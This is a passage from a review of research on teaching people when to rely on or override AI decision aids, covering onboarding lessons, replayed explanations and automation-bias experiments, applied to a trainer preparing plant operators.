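For their main experiment, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could type an answer or press a button to leave the question to an AI. The simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers removed a supporting sentence from each passage, which gave workers a reason to want help.

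One group of 50 went through the four steps on nine questions, each from a different topic, and then took a 15-question test. A second group learned from cases with highlighted words, but saw no contrasting cases or description of the region. A third group had no teaching but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it.

| Average score, out of 100 | Four-step teaching | Highlighted words | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
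|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

(The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.)

The four-step group did as well overall as people who had more information during the test. But everyone who took the test had been taught, could see the AI's answer, or both, so the experiment cannot show how much the teaching added. It also did not test tailored lessons, because the researchers chose the nine questions without using data on the workers' priors or abilities.

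Only 25 of the 50 workers in the four-step group wrote the right lessons, which had the form "AI is good at TOPIC" or "AI is bad at TOPIC". Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the highlighted-words group, only 14 workers got the lessons right.

Four-step workers whose lessons were accurate scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The lessons may not explain the difference, since a careful reader is likely both to write better lessons and to answer more questions correctly.

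Even accurate lessons had little effect on which questions people left to the AI. The AI was right on 7 of each worker's 15 questions, so a worker who pressed the button at random would have scored about 47 on the questions left to the AI. Workers with accurate lessons scored 53.4. Judging from the published averages, they left the AI roughly 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. Their own notes were on the screen the whole time. Perhaps they did not recognise the topics, or pressing a button was less work than reading a passage. A trainer who collects good written lessons from a class still has to check whether the trainees act on them.

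### Writing the lesson for the trainee

After half the workers wrote poor lessons, some of the same researchers automated the lesson writing. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, begin with data on how people behave before any teaching. In one task, 25 people judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, first alone and then with an AI's help. A computer model turned each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. The algorithm then searched for groups of similar images on which people relied on the AI too little or too much.

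A large language model describes each group in plain words, using captions of 15 images inside the group and five outside it. To check the description, the algorithm finds the outside image that fits it best and the inside image that fits it worst, and gives both to the language model, which tries again. In one example, the group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description did not mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A busy city street at night served as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

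The plant's trainer can do the same by hand. If his rule is "late in a long run", he can look for late-run cases in which the aid was right. He will find cases in which pressure also fell, and can add pressure to the rule.

Everyone in the experiments first read a card about the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy. Those who received lessons then judged one image from each group. After each judgment, they learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw the group's description, the recommended action and similar images. At the end, they repeated any lesson they got wrong. A second task used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and academic subjects, which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, answered with a one-sentence explanation. Each condition had 50 people.

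| Accuracy | Road images | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), although the paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.2. The lessons made no difference on the knowledge questions (p = 0.79).

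The researchers offer two reasons for the second result. People were far less accurate than the AI, and GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to try harder. The first reason matters more for the plant, because overriding the aid helps only when the operator can do better herself.

It is less clear why the lessons worked on the road images. Other participants received simpler lessons, without descriptions, on image groups found by a different algorithm. Their accuracy was 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that their own lessons gave people more than practice. But accuracy differed by only 2.2 percentage points between the two kinds of lesson, and the published standard errors imply that this difference is uncertain by about 1.9 points. Practice with feedback may therefore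 account for much of the gain.

The trainer should also have an engineer confirm each group the algorithm finds before teaching it. The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated data in which they had decided beforehand where the AI and the people would fail. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between its groups and the ones they had built in was 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for knowledge questions. The other algorithms they tried scored no higher than 0.11 on either.

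Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, argues more broadly for giving people the rule. In her view, learners who see only examples must work out for themselves which features matter, which can overload their memory. They may also fill gaps in their understanding by assuming that the system thinks like a person. Her method uses a "rule card" with an if-then statement, examples, the conditions that change the system's output and the probability that the rule holds. Learners then practise on new cases with immediate feedback.

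She tested the method in four studies of a program that classifies handwritten digits, and in a fifth on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. For the fifth, she compiled problems that drivers had reported on social media, and taught participants rules about lanes and about the car's overly cautious approaches. Participants predicted the car's actions better after training with the rule cards.

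A plant whose supplier will not share test results could follow the example of the drivers' reports and collect similar stories from experienced operators. However, people seldom report when a system worked, so a trainer could use the stories to write the rule but not to estimate the probability on the card.

None of these studies compared writing a lesson with reading the same lesson. Writing has one clear advantage in that it lets the trainer see who has misunderstood. The trainer could ask trainees to write their own rule first, then show them a prepared one and discuss the difference.

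### Replaying the aid's decisions

A recording can show deposits building up on a sensor over many hours, which a single case cannot. Armies use recordings and notes similarly in after-action reviews, where participants in an exercise discuss what they intended, what happened and what to change. A meta-analysis of 61 studies found that such reviews had a moderate effect overall.

Druce and colleagues built a review of this kind for the strategy game StarCraft II. A player defended a base with a squad of marines and could hand control to an AI. In the first version, the AI could do too many things in too many situations to explain in the hour available. For the final study, the researchers made the AI fail under specific conditions, in which it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One such condition was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number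 of marines. The AI performed poorly in about a third of the waves of attackers, so players had good reason to learn when to use it.

After an episode, players could watch a replay and select any of the AI's actions for an explanation. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes how the software produced the explanations. The developers recorded several hundred episodes and built a second model that predicted the AI's actions from facts a player could understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. This model was over 99% accurate on data the developers had set aside. The software changed those facts until the predicted action changed, then reported the difference. For example, it might report that the AI would have moved elsewhere if the top half had contained more than two enemies.

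An experimenter introduced each part of the replay screen, gave a tutorial and walked participants through the explanations. Participants read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant several times before they could explore freely. The researchers measured performance when people did the whole task themselves, when they had the AI but no explanation, and again after the explanations. They also tested participants' mental models.

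Participants' mental models and performance improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Participants became better at choosing when to use the AI. Some also learned to prevent its failures, for example by moving their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

The size of these improvements is hard to judge because the paper's text gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, and refers to a fuller account elsewhere. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents the software and sample explanations but reports no test of them. *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, by Charles River Analytics, the company that developed the system, repeats the claim of higher scores without giving figures.

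The explanations also came last, after participants had spent time with the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A separate group that watched the replays without explanations would help show whether it did. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a StarCraft II experiment that included such a group. Participants watched recorded games and then predicted the agent's next action. The plant's trainer would still want to know whether the explanations worked by themselves or only when read aloud with an experimenter in the room.

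Charles River Analytics reports that, in another of its studies, the same approach increased trust in a program that classified images of pedestrians. However, the 22 participants did not become better at predicting what the program would do.

### Beliefs that survive the explanation

Druce and colleagues report more about participants' beliefs than their scores. Participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and they expected this AI to resemble the opponents in commercial games, which developers tune to behave reliably. After seeing the AI fail a few times, several decided it was "terrible" and were reluctant to use it, though it did well in about two thirds of the waves.

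Others treated the AI as a person, thinking it was scared of big enemies or felt overwhelmed. One participant thought it planned to target the biggest attacker and controlled its marines individually. Behaviour as simple as attacking the nearest enemy prompted interpretations like these.

The most difficult participants for a trainer were those who understood a correct explanation but rejected it. They said it made no sense because no human would fail that way. This matched their own experience, since human players don't stop shooting because they have an odd number of marines.

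A plant operator could object in the same way. A human engineer who saw low flow and normal pressure would suspect the sensor at once, so the operator may refuse to believe that an expensive aid overlooks that possibility. Repeating the explanation is unlikely to persuade her. In the StarCraft study, the researchers said it helped to show starkly contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour and explain them consistently in the language of the game. The plant's trainer could replay two runs with the same low flow reading, one with a failing pump and one with a drifted sensor, and let her watch the aid make the same diagnosis in both.

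The trainer should also set expectations before the first replay. Druce and colleagues found in pilot tests that setting expectations was critical, although many people kept their wrong beliefs even after a warning. Trainees already learn from the briefing how often the aid is right, and the trainer could add that its mistakes will not look like a colleague's.

### Choosing what to explain in a replay

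The StarCraft software explained an action by describing what would have changed it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two other kinds of explanation on 124 people who studied an agent in a simpler strategy game. Saliency maps showed which parts of the screen the agent's decision depended on. Reward bars showed how many points of each type the agent predicted it would gain. Only the group that saw both had significantly better mental models than the control group, which saw neither. This does not establish that the combination was better than either kind alone, because chance could explain why only one group differed significantly from the control group.

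A better mental model score may not mean better predictions. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) tested explanations redesigned to suit a wider range of users. The redesign increased the 69 participants' engagement with the explanations and significantly improved their mental models, but it did not improve their predictions. Trainers should therefore keep the prediction test alongside any written account, whatever they show in a replay.

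Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In *CausalXRL* (October 2026), game experts mostly gave good ratings to diagrams of what caused a strategy agent's actions, though they could not always interpret the feedback loops. One said the diagrams made them "more confident in predicting the agent's next moves". Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study also felt they understood the AI's loan decisions until they saw their test results.

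Some of Anderson's co-workers later adapted the after-action review to AI agents. Their version takes people through a fixed series of steps for judging an agent from its actions and explanations, to help them decide when to rely on it. The main difference from the StarCraft study is that Druce and colleagues developed a particular kind of explanation and then found that people needed guidance to use it, whereas the adapted review starts with the guidance and can work with different kinds of explanation.

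The second approach suits the plant, which has to work with whatever explanations its supplier provides. The trainer could play a recorded run and stop it just before the aid makes a diagnosis. Trainees write down what they think the aid will diagnose and whether it will be right. The trainer then shows them the diagnosis, and one of them reads the explanation aloud and says what it means. The explanation might be that the aid would not have diagnosed a pump fault if the flow reading had been 10% higher.

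That statement would also be true if the sensor had drifted. Trainees therefore also need to see what the engineers found later, then search the recording for a sign that was visible at the time. In the drift case, they should find that the downstream pressure never changed.

### Failures that were not on the list

In Mozannar and colleagues' model of learning, practice on known failures doesn't help trainees with unknown ones, because a lesson applies only to cases that resemble the one it came from. In all other cases, the trainee returns to her prior.

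Their 2021 experiment offers a small check on whether the lessons carried over to new topics, because the nine teaching questions left out two of the 11 topics. On the questions they left to the AI, four-step workers scored 51.4 for the topics they had studied and 43.0 for the other two. The group without teaching scored about 57 on both. We would expect this pattern if the lessons did not carry over, but few test questions came from the two missing topics. The margin of error on the 43.0 is about 17 points either way, so the difference may be due to chance.

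The StarCraft participants who moved their units were inventive in applying what they had learned, but they applied it to a failure that the explanations had covered. Linja expects rules to transfer to new situations better than examples do. That is plausible for new instances of the same rule, such as a drifted sensor in an unfamiliar kind of production run, but the cards contain no rule for a failure mode that nobody has discovered.

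The habit of checking readings might carry over to other faults. An operator who has repeatedly traced bad pump diagnoses to a false flow reading may start to ask which reading lies behind every diagnosis, and whether a second instrument agrees. She could then catch a faulty temperature sensor that nobody had warned her about. But she could also begin to doubt everything, like the players who dismissed the AI after a few failures.

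The plant can find out which of these happens by leaving one failure mode out of the lessons. If the training list has five, the trainer teaches four and tests trainees on the fifth, mixed with similar cases in which the aid was right, then compares their d′ on those cases with their score before training. Different classes should skip different modes, in case one is easier to spot than the rest. Before trainees start live work, the trainer teaches them the omitted mode.

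## Letting trainees experience the aid's errors

A trainee working through selected cases expects some of the diagnoses to be wrong. In live work, a wrong diagnosis comes without notice, perhaps after weeks of correct ones, when she has other things to do. The trainer can warn her that this will happen, or he can put her on a simulator and let the aid fail without telling her when, which takes more time. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments to test whether experiencing such failures adds anything to the warning.

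### The Berlin simulation

Their participants looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, in a program called AutoCAMS. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings. An alarm then appears with a diagnosis from a decision aid. The participant can send the repair order that matches the diagnosis, or look at the readings and decide for herself. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the fault remains if she ordered the wrong one. She also has to record one reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking a diagnosis takes time away from these tasks.

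The readings a trainee needs for a check stay hidden until she clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. This lets the researchers log which readings she opens and compare them with the ones that would confirm or refute the diagnosis. But hiding the readings also makes checking more laborious than in a control room where they are already on the screen, so the error rates may differ in a real plant.

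All the participants were engineering students, who first spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid. The researchers then told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The experiments therefore compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience, and cannot show how much the warning achieved by itself. The warning was also very general. A more specific one, like the plant's briefing on when pump diagnoses go wrong and what to do about it, might have worked better.

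### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested practice with faults that the aid misses. They recruited 24 people and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. Everyone dealt with ten faults during practice. The aid detected and diagnosed all ten for half of the participants, but missed two for the others, giving neither an alarm nor a diagnosis. Trainees can't learn from a missed fault if they never find out about it, so the second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

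The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

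People who had experienced misses during the practice session watched the system more closely and were far more likely to notice the first fault the aid missed. The other group had almost caught up by the second, because its members had now experienced a miss too. That one miss seems to have taught them about as much as the practice session had taught the others. The groups were very small, though (apparently 8 of 10 people with practice noticed the first missed fault, against 2 of 11 without it), so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

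The practice did not change how people treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. This last comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone had experienced at least two misses by then. The overall rate is more informative, since it shows that most people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after watching the aid miss two faults.

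Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which some people experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. In an exploratory analysis, however, they did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported nothing wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found less complacency in a 2008 study when the aid had failed during training.

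People learned which function of the aid was unreliable without losing trust in the rest of it, which is partly what a trainer wants. But an operator who has practised with the clogged heater may watch the heater carefully and still accept false pump diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each of an aid's functions and the ways each can fail. Their results concern alarms and diagnoses, and do not show whether practice with a false pump diagnosis prepares anyone for a false valve diagnosis.

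### One failure and twenty successes

Operators will see many more correct diagnoses than wrong ones, so the trainer also needs to know whether the effect of a failure lasts through a long run of correct diagnoses. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 88 students into four groups of 22. Two of the groups met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the test session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

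| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after a failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Commission errors were much rarer among people who had already seen the aid fail (p < 0.03), but one more error in that group would have made the difference non-significant. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 people who had not seen the aid fail made the error, compared with 2 who had. The groups are too small to show that the benefit wears off, but these results give trainers no reason to assume that it lasts either.

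The evidence on checking is more encouraging. In the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, people with an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they took no longer to decide. The difference in checking lasted through all four half-hour blocks. Among people who saw the early failure, trust in the aid dropped sharply after it, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and took about 20 to recover, though it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. So people came to trust the aid again but kept checking it, which is close to how the plant's operators should use it.

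Manzey and colleagues found that error rates were about the same after the aid had given 5 correct diagnoses as after 20, although they had expected people to become more careless the longer the aid worked reliably. Their longest session lasted about two hours, and they acknowledge that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

### Checking without noticing

The first of the two experiments in the 2012 paper shows that people's failure to check is only part of the explanation for commission errors. Of the 56 participants, 14 worked without an aid. The other 42 had one of three versions, which gave only a diagnosis, added a list of actions, or also carried out those actions once the person had confirmed them. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 people accepted. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Giving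 the aid a smaller role did not significantly reduce the error rate, which was 43%, 50% and 36% for the three versions, respectively.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The people who caught the error had spent more time on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Those who accepted it had spent no more time than usual, and seem to have checked the readings out of routine without taking them in.

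In the experiment with 88 people, the researchers stopped the simulation right after each participant responded to the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis. Six had left out part of the check. Five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of these could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 people who had rejected the diagnosis, just four could not recall everything they had checked.

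Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". People may also have remembered the readings as fitting the diagnosis, because they answered the questions after accepting it. Inattention is the more likely explanation, given how long people spent on each reading in the first experiment. In either case, a supervisor who sees an operator tick off flow, pressure and temperature before confirming a diagnosis cannot be sure that she compared the readings with the diagnosis.

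### Can training prevent automation bias?

Taken alone, the conclusions of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seem to rule out much of this training. The review concludes that automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors, affects experts as well as novices, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

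This conflicts with the Berlin results only if "prevented" means that training makes no difference. The results agree with the weaker reading, that no training removes the bias completely. Two of the 44 people who had seen the aid fail still accepted the next wrong diagnosis, and 18% of those who had practised with missed faults overlooked another one. Manzey evidently did not take the conclusion to mean that training makes no difference, since he worked on both the review and the experiments, and the 2012 paper cites the review where it suggests that operators should experience failures in training.

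The experiments clearly support the review's conclusion about instructions. Every participant had been told that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it, yet in the 2012 paper's first experiment more than 40% of those with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. The warning may have prevented some errors, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

The review's point about experts is harder to compare with the Berlin experiments, whose participants were engineering students with a few hours' practice. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots advice on how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Correct advice helped, but when the advice was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their skill at the task did not prevent this, and the Berlin experiments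 do not show whether experience of the aid's failures would have.

### Practising the right habits

Trainees could also learn to check by doing it properly from the start, whether or not the aid fails. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with a machine-learning aid in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving. During training, they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Afterward, they chose how much to collect and when to switch the aid on.

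Once participants had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required. They still did better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues suggest that short exposure to good behaviour may be a practical way to train operators who want to make their own decisions. However, the comparison was with unaided trials, so some of the improvement may have come from the aid itself. The study also addressed a different problem from the Berlin ones, because its participants had to learn when an aid was worth using, whereas the plant's operators see a diagnosis whether they want one or not.

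People relaxed as soon as they could, so if the plant's trainer wants operators to look at two readings before they accept a pump diagnosis, he might require four during practice. He would still have to find out whether they take the readings in.

### Which failures to rehearse

The plant's trainer cannot rehearse every failure mode on his list, so he should start with at least one failure of each of the aid's functions: a fault that it misses and a fault that it diagnoses wrongly. The clogged heater and the false pump diagnosis are the obvious choices. If a later version of the aid also recommends repairs, operators will need practice with a wrong recommendation too.

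He can also favour failures that have serious consequences and failures that take effort to check. In the first 2012 experiment, people opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a check needed only two, but completed 91.1% of the steps when they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. The people whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip those adjustments. In the plant, asking a technician to test the flow sensor is one of these more demanding checks. Trainees should make the call in the simulator and keep the rest of the plant running while they wait for the answer.

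Failures that give the operator no visible sign don't belong in the simulator, because rehearsing them teaches her only that the aid is untrustworthy.

### How often the aid should fail in practice

Trainers have to include the aid's failures deliberately and tell trainees afterwards how rare they are. A failure that affects one case in 100 would be absent from 82% of randomly chosen sets of 20 cases, so most trainees would not experience it in a session of that length.

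The false pump diagnosis is common enough for him to use its real frequency. A practice shift based on the plant's invented test results could contain these cases, in an order that trainees don't know:

| Case | Number | Aid's diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor healthy | 15 | 1 |
| Flow sensor drifted | 5 | 2 |
| Heater clogging, no alert | 1 | No diagnosis |

At the pace of the Berlin test with 14 faults, this would take two and a half hours. One wrong diagnosis should come early, as it did for the Berlin groups that made few errors later. Another should come near the end, after a long series of correct ones, to show whether the trainee is still paying attention. The three drift cases in which the aid is right are meant to keep her from learning to reject every diagnosis late in a run.

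Trainees learn from the aid's failures, but they also learn from practice how often the aid is right, so adding failures can make them trust it too little. If half the diagnoses in the simulator are wrong, a trainee may reasonably decide to ignore the aid, and in the plant she would then do worse than if she had always followed it. A few failures were enough to make some StarCraft players give up on an AI that usually did well. The Berlin experiments used few failures (two misses in ten practice faults, or one wrong diagnosis at the start), so they don't show how many are too many.

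He can check for the damage himself by counting how often trainees override correct diagnoses. Some loss of trust after a failure is normal, and the Berlin ratings suggest it could last for 20 diagnoses. It becomes a problem when a trainee starts to reject good advice. She then needs more cases in which the aid is right and a reminder of how often it is right in the plant. Trainees should get the same reminder before any test in which half the diagnoses are wrong, because they may otherwise think the aid is wrong that often in the plant.

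### Talking through the failure

A trainee who accepts a false pump diagnosis in the simulator needs to find out that it was wrong. In the Berlin simulation, a wrong repair order left the fault in place, and trainees could see the result within a minute. The plant's simulator should respond as quickly. When the aid misses a fault, its display won't reveal the error, so the trainer needs a written record of what the trainee noticed, as Bahner and colleagues had.

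The instructor should stop the simulation before he gives the answer and ask the trainee what the flow and downstream pressure were. If she did not look at the pressure, he can show her on the recording where it was and why it mattered. If she looked but remembers a normal pressure as low, telling her to check more carefully will not help, because she already believes she checked. She could practise writing down the pressure, and what it suggests about the pump, before the diagnosis appears.

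He explains why the aid failed only after that. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues tested whether such an explanation adds anything to the experience. It might help trainees apply what they learn to errors they haven't seen. A trainee who has seen one false pump diagnosis knows that pump diagnoses can be false. If she also learns that the aid never checks its sensors, she has a reason to suspect the temperature reading when she meets her first false heater alarm.

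## Deciding which explanations remain in live work

When trainees finish on the simulator and start using the aid on real faults, the trainer has to decide how much of the explanation to keep on the screen. He can leave all four layers, keep a few lines, or show only the diagnosis. An operator who has learned about sensor drift may not need a reminder, but the sensor drifts only late in a long run, so she may have forgotten the lesson by then.

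### Novices who trained with an AI

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested the effect of AI assistance in training separately from its effect in later work. Across the two experiments, 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 scans as benign or malignant. The AI outlined the suspicious nodule in green, estimated the probability that it was malignant, and listed seven of its features, such as its volume and location.

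The researchers randomly assigned 84 people to each of four groups. One group had this assistance in the workshop, one had it while judging the scans, one had it both times, and one never had it. Half of the 30 scans showed cancer, and the AI was correct on 25 of the 30. The researchers warned everyone who had its help that it could be wrong.

| AI assistance | Accuracy | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
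| Never | 67.8% | 21% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 25% |
| In diagnosis only | 75.5% | 29% |
| In both | 81.3% | 17% |

Among people who had trained with the AI, those who still had it for the 30 scans scored ten percentage points higher than those who did not, so training with the AI did not replace having it. The training added 5.8 points for people who went on to use the AI. For people who did not, it added 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30. Even the best group did slightly worse than the AI alone, at 83.3%.

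The last column of the table should worry anyone who plans to install an aid without training. People who first used the AI while judging the scans missed significantly more cancers than people who never had it, though they were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms. People who had the AI both times missed no more cancers than the group without it.

These results also depend on how little the participants knew. The lecture and workshop taught them to recognise a malignant nodule, and the AI's annotations were part of that lesson. Participants who trained with the AI did better even when they no longer had it, so they must have learned something about diagnosis, not only about the AI. The plant's operators already know how to diagnose a pump. They need to learn where the aid fails, and He and colleagues describe no lesson on that.

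The training had a drawback for people who work in teams. The researchers calculated that a majority vote of three novices who had the AI only in training would give the right diagnosis 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been independent. That 6.4-point shortfall was slightly larger than the 5.1 points in the group that never had the AI, and much larger than the roughly 2 points in the groups that had it during diagnosis. Operators who learned from the same few examples may also make the same mistakes, so agreement from a colleague is weaker evidence than agreement from a second instrument.

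### What the 95% cutoff changes

He and colleagues conclude that training with the AI helped novices judge when to follow it and when to override it, but their main analysis supports only the claim about when to follow it. Among people who had the AI while judging scans, those who had also trained with it disagreed with 15.5% of its correct outputs, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. There was no real difference in how often the two groups disagreed with its wrong outputs (65.5% with the training and 66.7% without). In this analysis, an AI output counted as malignant if the probability it gave was at least 50%.

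The researchers then raised the cutoff to 95%, and the pattern reversed. People who had trained with the AI now disagreed with 81.2% of its wrong outputs, compared with 70.5% for the others. The difference on correct outputs was no longer significant. The training seems to have taught them to catch the AI's errors.

However, the new cutoff changed only how the researchers labelled the AI's outputs, not what the novices had seen or answered. Suppose a scan showed cancer, the AI put the probability of cancer at 80%, and a novice diagnosed cancer. She would count as following correct advice at the 50% cutoff, but as overruling an error at the 95% cutoff, because the AI's output would then be labelled benign.

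Raising the cutoff from 50% to 95% increases the number of wrong outputs from 5 to 13. The change can make a right output wrong only if the scan shows a cancer to which the AI gave a probability between those cutoffs, so at least eight of the 13 must be such scans. Most people would take a probability of 80% as a warning of cancer, so the 50% cutoff is closer to the advice the novices received.

The novices who had trained with the AI did better because they found more cancers while raising about as many false alarms as the others. Perhaps the workshop taught them that a middling probability often means cancer. That would help them interpret the AI's output, but not recognize when it is wrong. The finding about wrong advice is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests, because it comes from only five scans and the analysis treats each person's judgements as independent.

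### Taking the aid away halfway

In the second experiment, with 240 other novices, one group had full AI assistance for the first 15 scans. Another had, in the workshop only, a reduced version that showed the outline and the probability but no list of features. A third group never had the AI. Everyone judged the last 15 scans unaided. The group that had full assistance judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 82.4% for the group that had the reduced version and 77.8% for the group that never had the AI.

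People who used the AI for 15 scans and then lost it did better than people who worked alone throughout. This is reassuring about short exposure, but how months of use affect skill needs a separate test. No group kept the AI for the last 15 scans, so the experiment cannot show whether removing it lowered accuracy.

The group that trained with the reduced version provides the closest test of the explanation itself. In the 2026 revision of their paper, He and colleagues describe its benefit as smaller than that of training with full assistance in the first experiment. Their accuracy figures show a larger benefit (4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2), but the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different people and scored different numbers of scans. The list of features may have helped novices calibrate their confidence, since those who trained with the full version were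 better calibrated than those who trained without the AI, but those who trained with the reduced version were not.

Neither experiment included people who trained with an explanation and then worked with the aid's recommendation alone, the group the plant's trainer would most like to know about. He has to turn instead to studies that compared live screens with and without explanations.

### Explanations on the live screen

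After leading the study of the assembly-line game, Bansal tested live explanations with Wu and other colleagues in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions), so that each could correct the other. About 100 people worked in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

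None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% by themselves, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when it also explained its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

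The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less. Showing the case for a second answer, either always or only when the AI was less confident than usual, did not help significantly, and neither did having a person write the explanations. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had used the AI, only 5% of those who had seen explanations said they used them to check its reasoning.

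In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) got much better results with people doing their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw the AI's quality score, from 0 to 100, and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. The heatmap raised the workers' balanced accuracy, which weights good and defective boards equally, from 88.6% to 96.3%, slightly above the AI's own 95.6%. Workers with the heatmap were just as fast as those without it.

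The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% because they followed the AI's correct advice more often. But they overruled its wrong advice slightly less often, and they found the same share of lesions with or without the heatmap.

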